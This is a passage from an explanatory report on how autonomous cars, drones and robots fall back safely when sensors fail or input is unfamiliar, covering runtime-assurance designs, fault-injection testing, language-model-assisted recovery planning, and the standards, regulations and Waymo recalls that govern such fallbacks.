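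The combined system completed significantly more tasks than the shield alone, but its advantage over ranking alone was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers work for a robotics company and didn't test the ladder on a real robot. The shield also can't protect against hazards missing from its model, such as a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor doesn't detect.

In measurements of computing delays on real hardware, 0.4 per cent of decisions took longer than the 300-millisecond limit when a nearby server ranked the movements, and the robot had to continue without a fresh ranking. If decisions followed one another without a pause, at the median of 165 milliseconds each, this would happen about every 40 seconds. Engineers should test a fallback this frequent as part of normal operation.

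### When two rules conflict

If the delivery robot's lidar fails on a crossing, the rule in its table is to continue using the camera. That rule can't work if the camera has also frozen. The table's six input states form 15 possible pairs, and the engineers need a rule for every pair that can occur together.

*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car whose software marks each of five sensor signals as available or not, then selects normal driving, degraded driving or an emergency stop. Five signals give only 32 combinations, so all of them are easy to check. Six combinations satisfy the paper's formulas for two modes. If only the wheel-speed signal is missing, for example, both "emergency stop" and "normal" apply. According to the paper, the car can't continue normally without wheel speed, so the stop has to take priority. If the software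 checked the condition for normal driving first, the car would keep driving normally in this case.

Two requirements in Abbaspour and colleagues' example may also conflict. One requires a driver alert and controlled deceleration as soon as confidence falls below 0.80. The other starts the milder degraded mode only after confidence has been below 0.75 for over 100 milliseconds. If both use the same confidence score, the stronger response always begins first.

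Software that prioritised the wrong hazards contributed to Waymo's recall of 3,871 driving systems in June 2026. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report doesn't specify how many cars made each error. In April, six cars had entered construction zones in Phoenix after failing to recognise ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June.

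Avoiding another hazard is usually right, so the problem was how it was ranked against the closure. An absolute ban on entering the closed lane could cause a different accident if a lorry stopped suddenly and that lane was the only way round it. A better rule would let the car enter to avoid an imminent collision, then require it to slow down and stop or leave safely.

Waymo's new software gives construction zones a more appropriate priority, recognises them better, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing the car is probably the most robust change, because it reduces the danger to workers whether the car entered the zone because of a wrong priority or because it missed the signs. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

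Engineers can find some conflicts mathematically before a vehicle drives. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes a supervisor that switches from the normal planner to a safe-stop planner when satellite positioning fails. Its designers wrote the switching rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else, and verified that the supervisor followed them. This proves that the software selects the correct mode, but the review notes that it is much harder to show that a real vehicle can then safely make a high-speed emergency stop.

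### Testing the fallbacks

Engineers can test a fallback by deliberately causing the fault, a method called fault injection. They might cut the robot's lidar signal at different points on a pavement and a crossing, and measure when the robot brakes, how far it travels and when it calls staff. They should also restore the signal during the stop to test the return rule, and vary the length and spacing of faults. On Qantas flight 72, the dangerous case was a false reading that arrived just as a hold ended. A test that injected two spikes and gradually changed the gap between them could have exposed this case.

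By the 3/*n* rule, 300 successful trials in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that a fallback fails less than 1 per cent of the time under the test conditions. Testing all 15 pairs of input states this way would take 4,500 trials, so engineers need to run most of them in simulation.

Choosing faults at random can waste that effort. In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues presented DriveFI, a program that uses machine learning to predict which faults would be most dangerous in a given traffic situation. They applied it to driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu and found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours. Several weeks of random fault injection found none. So a system that passes thousands of random trials may still be vulnerable to a fault at a particular moment.

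Removing a sensor while the vehicle is driving tests whether the remaining sensors are sufficient. If testers unplug a real sensor without notifying the software, they also test whether the software can detect the failure, which the simulated motorway stop described earlier did not test.

To test unrecognised input, testers can set out objects that the developers didn't use in training. In 2016, Peter Pinggera and colleagues placed on roads the kind of cargo that falls off lorries and recorded it with a pair of cameras. Their method could detect obstacles only 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away. A car with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s² could stop in that distance from about 13 m/s (29 mph), but the experiment didn't test braking. A full test would also include harmless objects beside the road, like the boxes that stopped the planners in Wan, Shen and colleagues' simulations.

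Staged tests can't establish how often a fallback will fail in ordinary traffic. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest, as an example, a target of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million kilometres without an event. If a car misses the target, they suggest tightening its thresholds, for instance from 0.80 to 0.85. But a new threshold changes when the car falls back, so engineers can't simply count kilometres driven with the old threshold as evidence for the new one.

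## Can a fallback be guaranteed to work when it is needed?

Testers can measure how often a fallback works in the situations they stage, but a machine will also need it in situations that nobody staged. Some engineers have therefore proved that a fallback will work, provided that the machine switches to it early enough.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known fallback design, the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A capable controller runs the machine most of the time but is too complex to verify. A second controller is simple enough to verify and may do little more than keep the machine safe. A switch checks the machine's state at regular intervals and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

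The capable controller can then have any number of errors, as long as the simple controller and the switch are correct. This makes the design attractive for machines that run on neural networks, which engineers can rarely verify. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight control software has a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

Hanselaar and colleagues describe a closely related design for automated cars, the monitor-actuator pattern, in which a safety test checks each planned path before the car follows it. In the most basic version, the test uses the planner's model of the surroundings, so it can catch a bad plan but can't detect a pedestrian missing from that model.

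### The last moment to switch

A state is recoverable if the simple controller can take over in that state and keep the machine safe from then on. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state consists of its speed *v* and its distance *d* from the obstacle. If the simple controller brakes at a constant deceleration *a*, the recoverable states are those in which

*v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 metres to stop, but a switch that waits until an obstacle is that close acts too late. Suppose the switch checks the state every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the capable controller accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout those 0.3 seconds. The car then covers 6.1 metres, reaches 20.9 m/s, and needs another 36.4 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act at the first check that finds the obstacle less than 42.5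 metres away. If it waited for 33.3 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at 10.5 m/s.

Errors in the measurements and in the assumed braking move the last safe moment even earlier:

| What the engineers allow for | Distance at which the switch must act |
|---|---|
| Nothing but braking at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| Also the 0.3-second delay, with the car accelerating | 42.5 m |
| Also a distance reading 2 m too long and a speed reading 0.5 m/s too low | 46.4 m |
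| Also a wet road that halves the braking | 84.6 m |

Each allowance makes the guarantee cover more situations. It also makes the switch act more often when the capable controller would have coped.

### A backup plan at every step

It is usually impractical to work out in advance every state from which a drone flying among buildings could recover. But the drone only needs to check that its current state is recoverable, and one workable backup plan is enough to show that.

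Model predictive control suits this approach. The controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and then plans again from the new state. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) has the controller compute two plans at each step, which must start with the same action. The normal plan pursues the task, while the backup plan leads to a "recovery set", a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the perception system that might fail. For a drone that navigates by camera, the recovery set might be all the states in which it has landed away from roads.

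The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose that at step 10 the drone has a backup plan of 20 actions that ends with a safe landing. It carries out the first action, which belongs to both plans. At step 11, the other 19 actions still lead to the landing site, and adding "stay on the ground" makes a valid plan of 20 actions again. The planner may find a better backup, but it always has this one. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a drone that starts with a backup plan always has one. FASTER's stopping paths work on the same principle.

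If the monitor raises an alarm at step 11, the drone follows the backup plan from step 10, so it doesn't have to plan with camera data that have just become suspect.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Until the alarm, the drone's estimate of its own state is correct to within a stated bound.
- The monitor raises the alarm no later than the first step at which the error exceeds that bound.
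- Wind and other disturbances stay within the limits in the model.
- The measurements that the backup plan uses, such as speed and tilt, stay accurate after the camera's data become unreliable.

Engineers choose the bound on the error. A wide bound means the drone has to fly cautiously all the time, but narrowing it makes the drone abandon its task more often.

No monitor is perfect, so Sinha and colleagues turn the second assumption into a probability. They record trips in which perception failed and use them to set the alarm threshold. The probability that the machine stays safe throughout a trip is then at least

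1 − *δ* − 1/(*n* + 1) − *D*,

where *δ* is the risk the engineers accept, *n* is the number of recorded failures, and *D* measures how much the failures in service differ from the recorded ones. With *δ* at 4 per cent, 99 recorded failures and no difference, the guarantee is 95 per cent. If *D* is 0.3, it falls to 65 per cent. Engineers can't calculate a tight limit on *D* without further assumptions, so the figure is most reliable when they collect the recordings in the same conditions in which the machine will work.

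### A drone and an aircraft in simulation

In one simulation, a drone was landing by camera when its vision failed after 1.5 seconds. It crashed with an ordinary predictive controller, but with a backup plan it broke off the landing and flew up into open space. In another, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. A drone that looked for a backup plan only after its vision failed came down on the strip. One that kept a backup ready slowed down before the strip and crossed only once it had found a plan that ended on the far side. Keeping a backup ready therefore changes how a machine behaves even when nothing goes wrong. Both simulations assumed that the drone's monitor detected vision failures perfectly.

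Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. They trained the aircraft's neural network on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. With an accepted risk of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80 per cent of the runs in which it stopped, it would otherwise have run off the runway.

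These are good results from little data, but the only safety rule was to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A stationary aircraft therefore counted as safe, although on a real runway another aircraft might be about to land. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Guarantees that hold only inside the model

The aircraft's stop illustrates the main weakness of all these proofs: they cover only the conditions the engineers described, which may differ from the real ones. In the braking example, a car that allows for delays and measurement errors switches at 46.4 metres, but on an unexpectedly wet road it can still hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s. If it doesn't detect the obstacle, it doesn't switch at all.

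A fallback can also depend on the sensor that has failed. If the car's simple controller gets its distance readings from the same lidar as the capable one, a lidar fault disables both.

Sinha and colleagues address this second problem with backup plans that use only measurements that don't come from the suspect network. But each plan relies on what the drone detected before the failure, and the drone can't detect anyone who walks onto the landing site afterwards. The proof would cover this case only if the model included people moving, and the drone would then have to stay well away from anywhere a person could reach in time.

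Other designers try to make the fallback depend less on accurate perception. They widen safety margins, train the system to work without the failed sensor, or add a separate set of sensors.

### Margins that grow with uncertainty

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) increases a vehicle's safety margin when its perception becomes less certain. It uses a control barrier function, which gives each state a positive number if it is safe and zero if it is on the boundary between safe and unsafe. A filter adjusts the vehicle's commands as little as possible to keep that number from falling below zero. In the paper's tests, the number is positive as long as the vehicle isn't pointing at the obstacle.

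The margin is the perception network's uncertainty score multiplied by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty found on familiar data, after removing outliers. If that ratio is 5 centimetres per unit of uncertainty, a score of 2 gives a margin of 10 centimetres and a score of 20 gives one metre.

They simulated a small racing car whose network had learned only from small round obstacles, and sent it towards much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each version made 1,000 runs:

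| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for perception error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin based on a single network's uncertainty | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin based on an ensemble's disagreement | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was slightly better at telling unfamiliar obstacles from familiar ones, but it made a worse fallback because its uncertainty rose so sharply that the car usually stopped making progress. A second simulation washed out a four-legged robot's camera view, as fog would. Collisions fell from 97 in 100 runs to none, but the robot had no destination, so the test doesn't show whether it could still do anything useful.

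The absence of collisions is strong evidence that the method worked in these simulations, but it does little to support the theory behind it. A formal guarantee would need an error bound that holds, and in the most successful version the true distance to the obstacle fell within the predicted range only about 21 per cent of the time. Yun and Azizan say that covering the true value was not their goal, and they describe their safety assurances as empirical. The vehicles probably stayed safe because the margins made them behave more cautiously, and because they faced one stationary obstacle whose size the filter already had.

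### A robot that can walk without vision

Some machines can work without a failed sensor if they are trained to. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to cross rough ground using a depth camera, and to rely instead on measurements of its joints, rotation and tilt when the camera's data became unreliable.

A "teacher" controller first learned to walk in simulation with an accurate map of the terrain, which was hidden at random so that the controller also learned to walk without it. A "student" then learned to imitate the teacher using camera images, some of them deliberately corrupted. The student also learned to operate a gate that blocks visual data that look unreliable. Like the delivery robot's camera rule, the gate has two thresholds, closing when its score falls below 0.5 and reopening at 0.8.

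Under severe visual corruption in simulation, the robot crossed 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary terrain sections, including slopes and stairs. Without the gate and the uncertainty estimate behind it, the rate was 73 to 96 per cent. When the teacher had never practised without its map, the rate was zero on every type of terrain. So most of the benefit came from learning a fallback rather than from detecting when to use it.

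The gate was also less reliable with unfamiliar corruption, wrongly staying open on 24 per cent of steps with new patterns such as stripes, compared with 3 per cent with the kinds used in training. Wang and colleagues ran five trials of each combination of corruption, speed and terrain on a real robot. The robot never failed on flat ground. On stairs with heavy artificial motion blur, it succeeded in only three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. It also failed once with a flashlight shining into the camera and once with a waving mirror.

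The robot can also leap gaps and climb high platforms, but Wang and colleagues left these skills out of the corruption tests because both require vision. In Simplex terms, a robot in mid-leap is outside the recoverable states. To guarantee a leap, the system would have to run checks before take-off, for example that the camera has had a clear view of the landing spot and that the robot can complete the jump from memory.

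### A separate channel for stopping

Designers can also give the fallback its own sensors. The German research project UNICARagil, which ran from 2018 to 2023, built driverless prototypes with a separate "safe halt" channel that uses its own sensors to stop the vehicle if the main driving system fails. A fault in the main sensors or software therefore need not affect the channel.

A rough calculation shows how much that separation matters. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 hours, and the halt channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order at any moment. If the two fail independently, the vehicle loses both about once in 10 million hours. But if just 1 per cent of main failures have a cause that also disables the halt channel, such as fog or a power fault, it loses both about once in 900,000 hours, which is about 11 times as often.

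A channel that rarely does anything can also break without anyone noticing. If it breaks once in 10,000 hours and the vehicle tests it every 100 hours, it is broken 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Testing every 10 hours cuts that to 0.05 per cent.

Apart from the extra hardware, the main drawback of an independent safety channel is that it can conflict with the main channel. Hanselaar and colleagues explain that designers often keep the safety channel's model of the surroundings simple so that they can trust it more. When that model contains an object that isn't there, the car may abandon a good plan and brake hard. One remedy is to let the main planner use only ground that both channels mark as free. The car then steers round the false object instead of switching to the fallback, but it drives more cautiously.

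### Choosing a fallback with a language model

All these fallbacks are designed or trained before the machine sets out. A drone whose only fallback is to land on a particular roof has no safe fallback if that roof is on fire. Foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, can recognise this kind of danger, but they may take seconds to do so.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) presents AESOP, a two-stage system in which a fast monitor triggers a slower language model. The language model chooses among recovery regions that engineers have defined in advance, and a predictive controller keeps those regions within the drone's reach until the model responds. Keeping several recovery plans at each step isn't enough, because the drone keeps moving while it waits. In one simulated example, the available options had changed by the time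 the model responded.

In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment, AESOP landed the drone in the chosen region every time. This confirms that the controller kept the landing regions within reach, but not that the language model would choose well over a real city or that the regions would be safe when the drone arrived.

### Composing a fallback during the flight

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, go further with a system called FORTRESS. Engineers supply only a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a model that can interpret images marks suitable roofs, and another lists dangers to expect, such as high temperatures or people nearby. FORTRESS stores the answers, because getting them takes too long in an emergency:

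| Task | Average time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | 5.8 s | In advance |
| List possible dangers | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model | In advance |
| Compare the surroundings with those dangers | 0.01 s | After the alarm |
| Plan a path | 1.3 s | After the alarm |

The fast comparison works much like AESOP's monitor, using a smaller model to turn descriptions into lists of numbers. FORTRESS treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to a listed danger than descriptions of safe places normally are. This lets it tell a ladder from a person standing on a ladder.

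In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced a safe plan for landing on a roof more than 90 per cent of the time. A version of AESOP's planner that avoided only physical collisions sometimes led the drone close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another method avoided every detected object and often found no route. Ganai and colleagues also flew a real drone with FORTRESS, but external motion-capture sensors tracked its position, so the flights didn't test what happens when the drone's own position estimate fails.

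They report that the fast comparison is more accurate than asking a reasoning model on the spot. On data from a real four-legged robot in a room under construction, their best version scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's o4-mini 85 per cent, averaging the results for safe and unsafe scenes. However, that average hides the more dangerous kind of error:

| Method | Unsafe scenes missed | Safe scenes flagged | Typical time |
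|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, best version | 18% | 2% | 0.01 s |
| o4-mini, asked on the spot | 0% | 30% | 2.7 s |

o4-mini gave the better answers if a missed hazard does much more harm than a false alarm, but it was too slow for an emergency. The choice of smaller model also mattered, because the one that did best on the descriptions of road scenes missed 49 per cent of the unsafe scenes in the construction room. Newer models may do better, but engineers would still have to test them in each setting.

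### Written in advance or composed at run time?

Engineers can test a fallback written in advance as often as they like, and sometimes prove that it works under stated conditions. But they can't foresee every danger, so those conditions sometimes won't hold. A fallback that the machine composes during operation can respond to a danger nobody anticipated, but nobody can have tested that particular plan before the machine uses it.

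FORTRESS also lacks the property that the induction argument needs, because it looks for a safe path only after the alarm. It has possible landing places ready, but there may be no safe path to them. The search takes 1.3 seconds on average, during which a drone flying at 5 m/s covers 6.5 metres. Ganai and colleagues prove that the drone will follow a safe path closely enough once FORTRESS has found one. However, the proof covers only the dangers the system recognised, and it assumes that the areas to avoid are fixed, although people and vehicles move.

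The two approaches work best together. A foundation model can propose landing places and warn of unusual dangers during normal flight, when a slow answer does no harm. A predictive controller can then accept a proposed place only if it has a complete path to it, and keep an ordinary, tested fallback within reach in case the model proposes nothing useful. The drone would fly more cautiously, because it could go only where the tested fallback also works. But it would still have a plan when every roof is in use, a situation in which FORTRESS found none.

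## What do standards and regulators require?

Most rules specify who must perform the fallback, which failures it must cover, or what evidence the developer must produce. Few specify which fallback the developer must choose, and many are voluntary.

### Voluntary standards for cars

Besides SAE J3016, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, developers of driverless cars can follow UL 4600, a standard published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for its intended use.

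| Standard | What it demands for unrecognised or missing input | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 (levels of automation) | No particular response. It defines who performs the fallback: the driver at level 2, a person ready to take over at level 3, the system at levels 4 and 5 | How to perform it and where to stop |
| ISO 26262 (faults) | Detect a fault, such as a silent lidar, and reach a safe state before the fault can cause harm | Which state counts as safe |
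| ISO 21448 (limitations without a fault) | Search for conditions that defeat the sensors or software, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | How to search, and how much risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 (safety case) | Argue that the product copes with unknowns, and track surprises in service | The design, the tests and the pass marks |

None of the four is law, but a regulator can make one binding by referring to it. California, for example, uses SAE's levels in its permit rules to define which cars count as autonomous.

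ISO 26262 is the most precise about time. It requires the developer to work out how long a fault can last before it causes harm, as in the quarter of a second between the delivery robot's last lidar scan and its braking.

Developers can't list every unknown in advance, so UL 4600 requires them to measure how often their assumptions fail. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car meets an object it can't classify once every 1,000 kilometres, but the fleet's records show that this happens five times as often. The safety case is then weaker, even if no car has crashed.

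### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers level 3 cars that keep their lane while the driver looks away. Manufacturers must meet it to get approval in countries that apply it, such as Japan and European Union members, but not in the United States.

It requires the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. "Blocked lane" covers a sofa or a fallen tree, so the car has to stop whether or not its software can identify the object. A car with a top speed of 60 km/h must have a detection range of at least 46 metres ahead. After a half-second delay, it can stop within that distance by braking at about 3.7 m/s². If the weather shortens the range, the car needs a strategy such as slowing down or returning control to the driver.

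If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It then slows within its lane with its hazard lights on, decelerating at no more than about 4 m/s² if possible. After a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre immediately.

Stopping in the lane was a reasonable rule when the speed limit was 60 km/h, as it was originally. Since 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h. A vehicle approaching from behind at that speed has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy as it would at 60 km/h. The regulation now also allows automated lane changes, which a car needs to reach the shoulder from another lane.

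The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate binding approval rules for vehicles without a driver. The rules require the system to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The two sets share most of their technical content but differ in legal force.

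Global Technical Regulation 26 binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into its own law. The United States voted for the regulation but hasn't written it into law. UN Regulation 185 would bind manufacturers seeking approval in the countries that apply it, but it is still a draft, despite reports that it was adopted in June. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

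The central requirement is that the system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

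The fallback is a "mitigated risk condition". If a car needs a human fallback and that person doesn't respond, the car must reach this condition by itself, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle security company. The rules specify when a car must reach the condition, but not how or where, according to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The car should end up stationary with its parking brake on, and it could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. Cars with and without a human fallback might need different rules here, but the experts left that question to the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

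They also had trouble deciding what a car must respond to. One proposal would have counted animals as road users. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the wider definition would require a car to respond to insects. They postponed the decision, so for now each developer chooses a default response to an unidentified small creature in the car's lane.

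### Aircraft and ships

Aviation authorities check a design before it carries passengers, so guidance that isn't law can still determine what gets approved. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under this guidance, applicants should define the conditions in which a learned model works, and the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within them, checking how the inputs are distributed as well as whether each value is in range. This comes close to requiring out-of-distribution detection, although the proofs about such detectors mean that no applicant can promise to catch every unfamiliar input. Applicants choose the monitoring method and the fallback.

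ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance, applies the Simplex architecture to aircraft. The monitor, the switch and the simple recovery function need the full level of assurance, but the complex function they back up doesn't. Developers can use the standard to gain approval only where an aviation authority accepts it. They still have to choose a safe recovery action, which may be the hardest part for a drone flying over a city.

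Shipping regulation is at an earlier stage, and no binding international code yet covers the fallbacks of autonomous ships. The timetable that the International Maritime Organization set in 2025 called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 1 January 2032. Drafts require designers to define an "operational envelope" and the "fallback states" a ship enters when it can't stay inside that envelope. The right state depends on location, since a ship can anchor in shallow water but not in mid-ocean, and a ship drifting in a busy strait endangers others. Existing collision rules apply to all ships and require a proper lookout, but they were written for crews and don't cover camera failure.

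### Federal oversight in the United States

No US federal standard covers how an automated system drives. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards for equipment such as brakes, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk.

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a limitation without a fault. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", an argument developers could otherwise use to justify not testing for them.

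The letter created no new legal duty. Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of the month and said the agency would keep using its enforcement powers. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines or jail, but that it wasn't clear how NHTSA would punish a company.

Binding rules may follow. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which by law must be practicable and objective, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). NHTSA is also drafting its first major safety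 guidance for developers since 2017.

For now, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. It received 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. NHTSA says its follow-up on crash reports, including those for driver assistance, contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The reporting order covers crashes, so a car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything may never appear in the data.

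### California's freeway ban

California can act faster because companies need a state permit to run driverless cars there. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

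*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the California DMV cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" from Waymo cars repeatedly entering construction zones. The DMV's order bars driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The evidence must also cover emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The order in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they may drive themselves. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, but kept testing with trained staff at the wheel.

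Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, and cited a claimed 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. That figure is an average over all its driverless miles, so it gives little evidence of the risk to a road worker behind a line of cones.

On 19 November, Waymo filed the two whole-fleet recalls mentioned earlier. The first covers closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news report, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a remedy.

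The second recall follows a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The software apparently treated the order to stop as cancelled once it could no longer detect the officer. A safer default would be for the car to stay stopped until an officer releases it, and to call remote staff if the wait becomes too long.

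### Gaps that recalls have filled

Most of these recalls corrected a default or fallback behaviour that nobody had recognised as wrong until a car encountered the situation on a public road.

| Recall | What the car did | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Pulled over with a person underneath | New response after a collision |
| Waymo, 2024 | Gave a utility pole a low damage score | Corrected software and maps |
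| Waymo, December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Updated software |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Slowed for floodwater but didn't stop | Restrictions the same day, better detection later |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Missed construction zones or gave them too low a priority | Better recognition, new priorities, slower driving |
| Zoox, 2026 | Drove into heavy smoke | Updated software |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Moved off when it lost sight of an officer | Better response to manual traffic control |

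Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the flood, but the hand-signal repair did not reach the last cars until 6 November, six months after the crash.

At least two of the remedies didn't fully work. The Austin school district listed at least five illegal passes after Waymo said it had corrected the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations it cited had happened after the remedy (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The construction-zone incursions also resumed, although every affected car had the new software by the end of June. Without the number of buses and closures the cars handled correctly, it isn't possible to tell how much, if at all, the updates reduced the failure rate.

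### Prescribed behaviour or a safety case?

A regulator can prescribe a fallback, such as pulling over, or require the developer to argue that its chosen fallback is safe. It can also prescribe a result, such as not passing a stopped school bus, and leave the method open. NHTSA's planned competencies seem to be of this third kind. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, also supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in its comments on the UN draft (AAMVA, 2026).

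Morrison favours objective requirements because they let a manufacturer know for certain whether its vehicle complies. They also let a regulator compare companies and act on a failure without first having to pick apart a long argument from the developer. Safety cases have gone badly wrong before. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

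The argument against prescribing an action is that almost any action is wrong in some situations. A rule to pull over would have been right for the robotaxis that stopped in the middle lanes in Wuhan, but Cruise's car dragged a woman along the road when it pulled over. A safety case can justify different actions for different situations. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single bright-line performance measure.

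It is hard to test how a vehicle handles unrecognised input with a prescribed test. If a regulator publishes the strange objects it will put in the road, developers can train their systems to recognise them. Keeping the objects secret would avoid this, but US test procedures must let a manufacturer make sure in advance that its vehicle complies.

Tests also miss rare failures. If a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000, a test with 100 buses has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A fleet that meets 500 such buses a day would break the law once every two days on average.

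School buses, closed lanes and police officers are common and easy to describe, so a regulator can state how a vehicle must respond to them and test whether it does. Passing would be a minimum requirement and wouldn't prove that the failure rate is low. Where a vehicle should stop after a sensor failure depends on too many circumstances for one rule, so a safety case is more useful there, provided that someone independent tries to refute it.

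Regulators need data from the road to find out where the tests and arguments were wrong. The UN rules require manufacturers to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the guidance, points out that they don't require a report when the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. A robotaxi that stops in the middle lane of a ring road could therefore count as a success. The experts could use their next draft amendments, due by January 2028 according to GlobalAutoRegs, to define an unsafe stop and require companies to report it.
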